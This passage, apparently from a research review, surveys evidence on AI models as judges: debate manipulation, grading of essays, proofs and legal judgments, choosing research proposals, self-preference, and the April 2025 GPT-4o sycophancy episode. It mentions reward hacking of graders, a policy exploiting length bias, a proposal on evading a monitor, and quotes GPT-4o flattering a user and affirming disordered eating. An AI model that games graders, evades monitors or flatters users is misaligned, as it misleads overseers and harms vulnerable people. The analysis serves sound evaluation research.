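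A person reviewing 976 programs gets tired and starts to skim, whereas a model reads the last one under the same conditions as the first. A person may also know things the model doesn't, such as what she wants the program for. She may respond differently to persuasion too, and whether debate works depends largely on how the judge responds to persuasion.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in a manipulative style, such as jargon, logical fallacies or needless length. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The study was too small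 to show which styles worked.

The effect might be smaller in a real debate, where the opponent could point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. In this experiment, the researchers left the opponent's statements unchanged. They also excluded 31 people who failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than a typical hurried rater.

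Liu and colleagues had six language models judge the debates before any people saw them. They kept a manipulated debate only if it shifted at least one model's judgment towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and they rewrote the others until they passed. Because of this selection, the study can't show how well models predict human verdicts. It would miss a style of argument that fools people but doesn't shift any model's judgment, and so would a developer who tested debate only on model judges.

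## Tests of models as graders of proofs and student work

Researchers can directly test a model as a judge by having it mark work that experts have already marked. The results matter to universities because marking is expensive. They also matter for training, since a model that can mark a student's proof might be able to find the mistake in a rater's correction. However, many of the best-known tests use work that other models wrote, and people may make different mistakes than models do.

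### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is how often the model and the expert give the same verdict. This rate is misleading when most of the work deserves the same verdict. If 90 of 100 student proofs are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time. A grader that catches six of the ten faulty proofs and wrongly fails six correct ones also agrees 90% of the time, although it is far more useful.

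Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned passes at random. For the grader that passes everything, it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9, so kappa is zero. The other grader passes 88 proofs, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12, or 0.804, and its kappa is about 0.49.

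For marks on a scale, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point miss counts sixteen times as much as a one-point miss. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) gives 0.70 as the level required for automated scoring in real use, and cites a synthesis of 65 studies in which language models scored from 0.00 to 0.97. Many studies also report correlations, which don't measure leniency, so a grader that added two points to every expert mark would correlate perfectly with the expert.

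All these figures need a yardstick, and the usual one is how well two human markers agree on the same work.

### University assignments and essays

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) uses 761 undergraduate psychology assignments from three UK universities. Staff had marked the assignments out of 100, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked them too. The best agreement with staff marks from any model or combination of models, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

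Each assignment had only one official mark, so the comparison with human markers relies on earlier studies, in which correlations between pairs of markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model at Cambridge fell within that range, with a rank correlation of 0.67 with staff marks. The best single models at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43) fell slightly below it.

All three models bunched their marks around 61. When staff marked two assignments ten points apart, the models typically put them only about three points apart. On average, the models gave 11.6 points too many to work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 too few to first-class work (70 and above). Telling the models to avoid bunching didn't help. Stretching the marks afterwards restored their spread but increased the average error, because it also enlarged the models' mistakes.

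Even an excellent marker would show some of this pattern. Some work gets a very high mark partly because the marker was generous, so a second marker would on average give very highly marked work a lower mark. If two markers' marks correlate at 0.7 and one puts an assignment 12 points above the mean, the other will on average put it 8.4 points above, a drop of 3.6. At a correlation of 0.47, the drop would be about 6. Chance therefore probably explains part, but not all, of the 11.9-point gap.

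The models also made the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent, and averaging their marks did not reliably improve on the best single model. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, which was also where they agreed least with staff. A university that used one model to check another's marks would therefore learn little about whether either was right.

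### Length and style

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and word count. Together, the university and a summary of these features explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in staff marks. Some of this difference arises because error in the staff marks makes them harder to predict. If 70% of the variation in staff marks reflects real quality, correcting for the error would raise the 11% to about 16%, still about half the models' figure. Longer assignments and those with richer vocabulary tended to get higher marks from both staff and models. Sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' marks but had no detectable relation to staff marks.

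*Close in Order, Off in Scale* tested models with publicly available weights on grading student essays. After the researchers used a few dozen human-scored essays to convert each score to the human scale, essay length agreed with the human marks better than any model did. Combining length with the models' scores gave a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, of 0.716 with 25 human-scored essays and 0.758 with 100, compared with 0.745 for two human raters.

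This shows that a grader can match human agreement while relying heavily on something other than the argument. The raters didn't necessarily reward padding, since students with more to say tend to write more. But if students learned about the formula, they could pad their essays, and its agreement with human raters would probably fall. A policy trained against such a grader could exploit it in the same way.

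### Answers on which the raters disagree

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could replace one human rater. They used 631 German-language answers from an assessment of critical online reasoning, in which students searched the web and then wrote about questions such as whether a town should build a wind park or how to treat a toddler's ear infection. Two to five trained raters had marked each answer on points such as whether the argument was coherent or whether the student had named the most likely diagnosis.

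The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and allows for several raters and missing ratings. Alpha reached a tentatively acceptable level on only 5 of 31 measures in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine. When raters judged whether students had made a serious attempt at a task about pilots' pay, they were unanimous on 93% of answers, yet alpha was only 0.15. Almost every answer had received a yes, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement, and the raters seldom agreed on which answers deserved a no. Disagreement over a few unusual answers can therefore produce a low alpha.

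Baumartz and colleagues then replaced each rater in turn with each of many combinations of model and instructions. For 91 of the 103 measures, at least one replacement left the group's agreement no lower than before. This is a best case, because each measure had roughly 50 combinations and usually three or more raters to replace, often giving 150 or more chances to succeed. Only 14.6% of the tested configurations passed, and the best one varied with the task and the criterion, so a university that had to choose a model in advance would probably do worse.

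A model can also raise the group's alpha by replacing the one rater who was right and making the same mistake as the others. The researchers acknowledge this, but they had no agreed correct marks to check for it. To protect the students' data, they used only open models they could run locally, so larger commercial models might do better.

### Student proofs

Markers of mathematical proofs still have to decide how serious an error is, although proofs should leave less room for opinion. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) took 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a computer science course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked every answer with the same rubric. The system also had the instructor's solution.

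The two assistants chose the same rubric item for the quality of the solution 87% of the time. The model matched the graduate assistants 67% of the time and the undergraduates 63%. On the last part of the question, the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of answers, but the model agreed with each of them on only 33%. These are raw percentages, so they may overstate agreement on the easier parts, where most students could have earned the same mark.

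Missed errors often explained disagreements between the two assistants, but they weren't the main reason for the model's low agreement. The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off for leaving out steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. A lecturer could probably fix the first two problems by explaining the course's conventions. Penalizing a different approach is more worrying in a judge of reasoning, because the proof may still be valid.

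The model's written comments were more useful than its marks. Thirteen other assistants ranked anonymous feedback on the same work. In the 81 cases where both human assistants had commented, the rankers put the model's feedback first 28 times, more often than any other option, and last 23 times. They liked its detail on work with major errors but found the feedback too long on work that was nearly right.

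*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Imperial College London, used 65 solutions to first-year problems. Three experienced students on the research team wrote the solutions, some with deliberate errors that a struggling student might make. Two human graders gave the same mark out of 5 only 32% of the time, and their marks had a correlation of 0.49. One of the researchers then reviewed every disagreement and set the final mark.

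Various models wrote feedback on the solutions, and other models turned that feedback into marks without seeing the students' work. With feedback from GPT-4.1, the best of the models, these marks had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.64 with the final human marks. This is higher than the correlation between the two human graders, but it doesn't show that the model marks better than they do, and a model could exceed that correlation while still being far from perfect. Suppose each grader's mark is the true quality plus an independent error. If two equally good graders correlate at 0.49, a perfect grader would correlate at √0.49, or 0.70, with either of them, and more strongly with a reconciled mark that contains less error.

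The researchers had also used 32 of the 65 questions to develop the instructions, which probably inflates the result. The conversion of comments into marks was also sensitive to wording. In an early test, changing "correctly identifies" to "proves" in a grader's comment could move GPT-4o's mark from 0 to 5.

### Olympiad solutions with planted errors

Mathematics competitions have detailed marking schemes, and experts who use them agree more closely. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People then planted subtle errors in them, such as applying a lemma without justifying it, each designed to lose particular points. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7, and their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.76.

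None of the 14 models tested on these solutions reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, even when given a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without this material, the best score was 0.53. Adding it raised kappa by an average of only 0.06, and some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with it. The researchers found that such models often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

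In a comparison of four models that had the reference solution and the marking scheme, three were also too generous, giving on average between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many out of 7. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave 0.6 too few. Planted errors may be especially easy to miss because the rest of the solution is correct and closely resembles the reference, whereas a student who misunderstands a lemma will often show signs of confusion elsewhere.

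Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having a model defend each of the eight possible marks and then repeatedly rate how fair those defences were. For Gemini 3 Pro, a majority vote of 16 attempts gave a weighted kappa of 0.45 and overmarked by 1.4 points on average, while this method gave 0.63 and overmarked by 0.3. The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so the exact gains are uncertain. The method also needs a reference solution.

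### Model-written proofs

Most large proof-grading tests use solutions that models wrote. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 such solutions to 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each with an expert mark from 0 to 7.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested whether a grader has to be a leading model. Each model received the problem, a reference solution and the proof to be marked, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. On a sample of 200 proofs, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 87.5% of verdicts (kappa 0.72), and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% (kappa 0.68). Failing every proof would have given 71.5% agreement and a kappa of zero. The open model's 87.5% was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, so the two models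 agreed with the experts about equally often. The open model cost about a hundredth as much, but the leading models were somewhat better at ranking the proofs by quality.

Having a reference solution probably helps cheap models a lot. Grayzel cites another study, without reference solutions, in which cheap models were about 10% less accurate than leading ones. A developer checking a proof of an unsolved problem has no reference solution, so a cheap grader would be riskier.

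Grayzel also combined three cheap models and tried different rules for passing a proof on the full set. The published figures make it possible to work out the false positive rate, the share of bad proofs that each rule passed:

| Rule | Agreement with experts | Good proofs passed | False positive rate | Share of passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 80% | 95% | 28% | 36% |
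| Majority of the three models | 86% | 91% | 16% | 26% |
| All three models must pass it | 88% | 78% | 7% | 15% |

Agreement differs by only 8 points between the rows, but the false positive rate falls by three-quarters. The false positive rate matters more for training, because wrongly passing a bad proof rewards it.

The last column also depends on the mix of proofs. About a third of these proofs deserved to pass. If only 5% did and the strictest rule's other rates stayed the same, the rule would pass about 39 good proofs and 65 bad ones out of every thousand graded, so more than 60% of its passes would be wrong. A model training on very hard problems could easily produce such a mix.

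Much higher agreement figures usually describe averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports that an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with expert averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Errors on individual proofs largely cancel in an average, so a grader can rank models well and still misjudge many of their proofs. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checks when individual marks matter.

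*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) evaluated a proof-writing system mainly with an automatic grader, and experts marked some of the runs. The paper treats a gap between the automatic and expert marks as a possible sign of reward hacking, where the system finds ways to satisfy a grader without proving the result.

### Finding the faulty step

A grader can give a proof the right mark without finding its mistake. It may notice only that the final answer differs from the reference, or take off three points for a step that was fine. The agreement figures for Olympiad proofs compare only marks, so they don't rule this out. Testing for this requires more detailed ground truth. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of graders on university-level proofs, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours writing justifications and marking where each error occurred. They were told to give full credit to any complete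 proof, even if it took a different route from the reference.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) had 24 models work with proofs in a simple formal notation, so that a program could identify the first substantive error. The models often used a faulty inference in a proof but rejected it when they saw it by itself. This finding concerns the models' own proofs, but it suggests that a grader might catch more errors in a student's proof by checking each step separately. A step that depends on an assumption made much earlier would still be hard to check this way.

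Experts also agree less often about the reasoning than about the result. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts independently marked models' answers to 18 research-level questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. If each expert had found incorrect logic in half of the answers, 66.7% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.33.

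### A legal examination

In law, a grader has to check whether the cited provisions exist and apply to the facts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the qualifying examination for the Polish body that decides public procurement disputes. Each model wrote a judgment on a case. The official examining committee marked these judgments, and then GPT-4o marked them too, given the official criteria and a correct legal analysis.

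| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three judgments that the committee failed. It also gave the best and worst judgments nearly the same total. Its marks for language and style were within a point of the committee's for two of the three judgments. The large differences were in legal substance, where the committee found that the judgments cited provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply.

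Good prose may have hidden the faults. The committee said that the judgments looked valid at first glance and that the errors became clear only on closer reading. But the study didn't include the same reasoning in worse prose, so we can't tell from it whether fluency caused the high marks. It also tested older models, and on only three texts. The committee probably knew that models had written the texts, which might have made it stricter, but this is unlikely to have lowered its marks by 50 points or more.

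### When the examiners are wrong

All these tests treat the experts' marks as correct, but the marks are sometimes wrong. In *IMProofBench*, some of the graders who gave a second opinion marked an answer as wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. A model that recognised the theorem and graded the answer correctly would have had a lower rate of agreement with those graders.

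Suppose examiners give the wrong verdict on 10% of proofs. A perfect grader would agree with them 90% of the time, but a grader that had learned to copy most of their mistakes could agree 95% of the time and would look better. This is a particular risk for models trained on examiners' marks.

Models can also influence the marks that researchers later use to test them. Human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, could read a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini of possible problems in a proof. These summaries could have inflated o4-mini's agreement with the judges, but the researchers found no significant difference in agreement before and after introducing them.

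Researchers who plant errors in solutions depend less on examiners, because they know what they changed. They could also test the experts on the same solutions and count how many of the errors people and models each find. The count would cover only the kinds of error they thought to plant.

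## Tests of models against expert opinion where no answer is known

A researcher's judgement that one project deserves six months of work and another doesn't is hard to correct, because nobody has done either project yet. It is much easier to correct an examiner who misses an error in a proof, since the examiner will usually accept the correction once someone points it out. Judgements about which projects deserve the time can only be checked against what other experts think and what happens later, and researchers have tested models against both.

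### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose between AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. It started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had written for a research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, such as why defences that do well on standard tests keep failing against new attacks, and then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The final collection had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposed testing whether a model trying to evade a monitoring system benefits from observing it, for instance by timing its delays.

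Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each question. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each question had two such pairs, so Baig and colleagues could check how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair:

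| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that researchers at first agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Discussion alone didn't raise it, perhaps because two people who talk a proposal through may move towards a view that the other pair doesn't share. The filter alone gave 59%, but the 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons, so the difference between the two could be due to chance.

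The final test included a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions. Each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

### How far the models fell short

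Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of the pairs. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

The human figure is an approximation. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues randomly chose one score for each proposal from the two people who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which was higher. The scores differed for 85 of the 92 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe people who had discussed the proposals, on pairs about which one of them felt sure, whereas the models judged alone. It would be fairer to conclude that the models did worse than researchers who had talked to a colleague, though even these researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

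The models' scores have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result could be luck. But with more reasoning, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time, which is some evidence that the result wasn't luck.

Fable 5 also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. On those, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question better, although judges were instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Part of the shortfall therefore seems to come from following the prompt closely, which developers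 may be able to correct more easily than poor research judgement.

Strong performance on other tasks doesn't seem to carry over to this one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on TASTE. The lowest score, about 41%, is consistent with guessing, since a model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%.

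TASTE may be harder than ordinary research judgement because of how its proposals were produced. Opus 4.6 wrote them and selected the best of many drafts at several stages, which probably removed most of the faults it could recognise before a researcher saw any proposals. Other models may recognise much the same faults, so they might do better on proposals written by people, with the bad ones included.

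### Accepting flawed research plans

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used research plans that people had written and carried out. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference whose reviewers rate each paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. They kept papers on which confident reviewers agreed, dropped those with middling scores, and had a model reduce each remaining paper to a proposal without the results. This gave 1,099 proposals, 641 rated sound and 458 rated unsound. Twelve models then judged whether each proposal's planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis.

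| Average of 12 models | Neutral instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals accepted | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Unsound proposals accepted (false positive rate) | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Average accuracy on the two kinds | 58.9% | 58.2% |

The strict instructions told models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. Models then rejected proposals much more often, but on average they were no better at telling the two kinds apart (last row). The effect varied by model. GPT-5.4 had the best balance under neutral instructions but rejected every proposal under strict ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from about 63% to 69%. A developer who used such a model to screen research ideas could get very different approval rates just by changing the wording of the instructions.

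The ICLR reviewers behind these labels saw the whole paper, including the results, so they may have judged a good plan unsound because the researchers carried it out badly, which can't be detected from the plan alone. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Against their verdicts, the models' average false positive rate under neutral instructions was 64.8%. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so some of these verdicts are surely wrong, but the reviewers' access to the full paper doesn't seem to fully explain the models' leniency.

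In TASTE, a model has to choose one proposal from each pair, so a tendency to approve can't affect the results. Comparisons are therefore the better test of whether models can rank ideas. Someone who plans to let a model decide which experiments to run also needs to know how good a proposal must be for the model to approve it.

### Learning from publication records

Researchers can use judgements that journals have already made instead of asking experts for new ones. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, sorted 19 management journals into four tiers of prestige. They reduced 120 recent articles, 30 from each tier, to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it. The task was to name the tier of the journal that published each article.

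| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Average journal editor or board member | 36.2% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on earlier articles | 59.2% |

The winning model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers. The majority figures exclude pitches with tied votes. The 48 editors and board members tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. Gong and colleagues repeated the training in seven other social sciences, without expert panels for comparison. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

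Much of the gap between the trained model and the experts may come from the four-way format. The experts barely agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to (a kappa of 0.047), but they agreed moderately on the order of the pitches. Two editors may agree that one idea is better than another but disagree about which tier each belongs in. The trained model could learn the boundaries between tiers from thousands of examples, while the editors had none. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked for the better one, GPT-4.1 picked the one from the higher tier 76.0% of the time without special training and 84.3% of the time with it. GPT-5.2 reached 78.7%. So models that were close to chance at naming tiers could rank pitches fairly well. The editors didn't take this version of the test, so it's not known whether the trained model ranks ideas better than they can.

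A journal's tier is also a doubtful measure of an idea's quality. Editors accept articles partly for their data, methods and writing, which the pitches leave out. A model might do well by learning which topics and phrasing each journal favours. Gong and colleagues reply that models without this training would then have done better, since they have probably seen plenty of text about which journals are prestigious. But the training also teaches a model what each journal's articles sound like, which it couldn't learn just from knowing that the journal is prestigious.

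Their own tests give mixed evidence on this. When they shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, apparently because it had relied on the wording. The 85.5% in psychology is suspicious for another reason. Gong and colleagues cite a synthesis of 48 studies in which reviewers of the same paper agreed only slightly better than chance. If luck affects where papers are published that much, the merit of the idea alone shouldn't predict a journal's tier so accurately. The model probably relies on something more consistent than reviewers' opinions, such as each journal's scope or house style.

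Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy and warn that a model trained on it may inherit journals' bias towards incremental work. They propose using such models only to sort submissions, with people judging the uncertain ones. Citations are another possible proxy. *TastyBench* found that models were bad at predicting how fast papers would gather citations, but its authors suspect that the measure is flawed.

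### Judging research by its results

A test doesn't need expert opinion if someone carries out the research that the model chooses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill couldn't be mistaken for good judgement. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

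The main measure compares how much computing the model's and the expert's experiments need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. With only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above 1.

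A large multiplier doesn't require much better results. Suppose an expert works for 40 hours but gets 98% of the way to her final score in the first 10. A model that is only slightly better could reach her final score in 10 hours, for a multiplier of 4. This may be why the multipliers of leading models have doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months.

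The tasks differ enough that models can outperform experts on *TasteVal* and still score near chance on TASTE. In *TasteVal*, the model is given a problem, sees a score after each experiment, and can change course. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked problems with quick feedback. A judge in TASTE must decide whether a problem is worth working on and never finds out what would have happened.

Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, tested a choice closer to that one. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments, in sets of five. They set a threshold for each experiment, predicted whether the result would pass it, and ranked the experiments in each set by how much they were worth pursuing. Other copies of two of the models then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. Most research never shows how the experiments a panel rejected would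 have turned out, because nobody runs them.

Three models rated the finished experiments and judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The proposing model's top choice was the most valued of its five experiments more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first. The models' predictions beat a simple base rate but were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy that had seen only the paper and the five plans, so the extra reading and searching apparently didn't help.

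Even a known result needs interpreting. For one paper, four sets of proposals included a test of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the three reviewing models thought that all four results supported the idea. Three of the plans had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Scoring the plans only by whether they passed would have marked down the more demanding one.

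Developers have started to collect unpublished results, which models can't have memorised. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether unpublished experiments by seven academics supported their hypotheses. Bio-Probe has only 21 results, which is too few to distinguish skill from luck.

### Models judging their own work

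A model that chooses between its own idea and someone else's may favor its own even when the other is better. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has been testing models on its own regular tasks, such as planning research projects, and judging them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which the two best models scored 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

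This preference can arise without a model recognising its own writing. If a model's standard for a good plan is thorough coverage, it will write a thorough plan and then, as a judge, rate that plan highly. Removing the names wouldn't help, because the model would still apply the same standard. This is the shared blind spot described in earlier sections, and it matters for methods such as DeepSeek's, in which the model in training also judges its own answers. The preference is sometimes correct, because a model's work is sometimes better. It is a bias here only if Epoch's staff were right that the human work was better.

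The *RTASTE* results show that self-preference doesn't always dominate. Three models from different developers reviewed the experiments, and two of them had also proposed some. Kanke asked the reviewers which experiments went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. Two OpenAI models had proposed two-thirds of the experiments they picked, and came out ahead with each reviewer, including Claude Opus 5.5, which had proposed far fewer. A developer who must use models as judges can at least check whether judges from rival companies agree. TASTE provides no evidence about self-preference, because one model wrote both proposals in every pair.

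### When a model and the experts disagree

In the management study by Gong and colleagues, a pair of trained models named the right tier on about 36% of the untied pitches when the experts' majority had named the wrong one. By the test's standard, the models judged those pitches better than the experts did. But an editor who still thought one of those ideas was weak could argue that the journal had made a mistake. When experts disagree, a difference between their judgment and a model's could mean that either is wrong.

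Agreement scores are a poor guide to which reading is right. Suppose each expert picks the better of two proposals with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Before any filtering, the 53% agreement in TASTE gives a p of about 62%, so a perfect judge would match an expert's choices only about 62% of the time, while another expert would match them 53% of the time. A test with 92 pairs could hardly tell the two apart. After filtering, agreement is 77% and p is about 87%, so a perfect judge would stand out clearly. But the filter achieves this by dropping the pairs that experts find hard, where a model would have the best chance of catching something they missed. The calculation also assumes that experts don't share mistakes. If they all overrate a fashionable method, a model that doesn't will score lower.

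Researchers therefore need evidence beyond the score. They could send the disputed pairs to a new panel that knows neither verdict. If the new experts agree with the model more often than with the first expert, the model has probably caught that expert's individual mistakes. Larger panels remove more of these mistakes, but adding raters doesn't always help. In the management study, each pitch had about 21 ratings from junior researchers and about three from editors and board members. Random groups of juniors the same size as the expert panels did about as well as those panels, and the full junior panel did no better. The extra votes may have added little because the raters shared their mistakes or because the pitches lacked the information needed to answer correctly.

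Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions in TASTE and had a model classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found it confusing, and in 9% one of them didn't know about earlier work. About a third of the disagreements therefore came from problems that a colleague could clear up immediately. A model could play the colleague's role. If it objects that someone has already done the experiment, the expert can look up the paper. But a fluent model may also change experts' minds when it is wrong, as happened in the experiments on AI help. Researchers could measure this by having the model argue, in half of the discussions, for the proposal it had rejected. If experts changed their minds just as often in those discussions, their agreement with the model would not be evidence that the model was right.

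Another 23% of the disagreements were about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work on other systems. Only results can settle those, and they can overturn a panel's judgment. Kanke recounts that experts in a study by Si and colleagues rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the model's advantage disappeared when people carried the ideas out. Testing every idea is practical when each experiment takes 45 minutes on one chip, as in *RTASTE*, but not when it takes months. Some AI safety proposals also concern systems that don't exist yet, so results may come too late to help choose between them.

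In the remaining 21% of disagreements, researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Neither results nor a larger panel would settle these, because two people can agree on everything an experiment is likely to show and still disagree about whether it is worth knowing. A model that sides with one of them is not making a mistake the other could point out.

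## What systems in use show

People who use AI in ordinary life ask their own questions, and a bad answer can end a friendship or keep a paper from being published. Evidence from real use covers very large numbers of these people, but there is usually no ground truth to check the answers against. It also shows less about causes than experiments do, because companies and conferences often change several things at once and keep no comparison group.

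### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model available through ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become far too flattering. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

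About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account published on 2 May 2025, described several changes that may have combined to cause the sycophancy.

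OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

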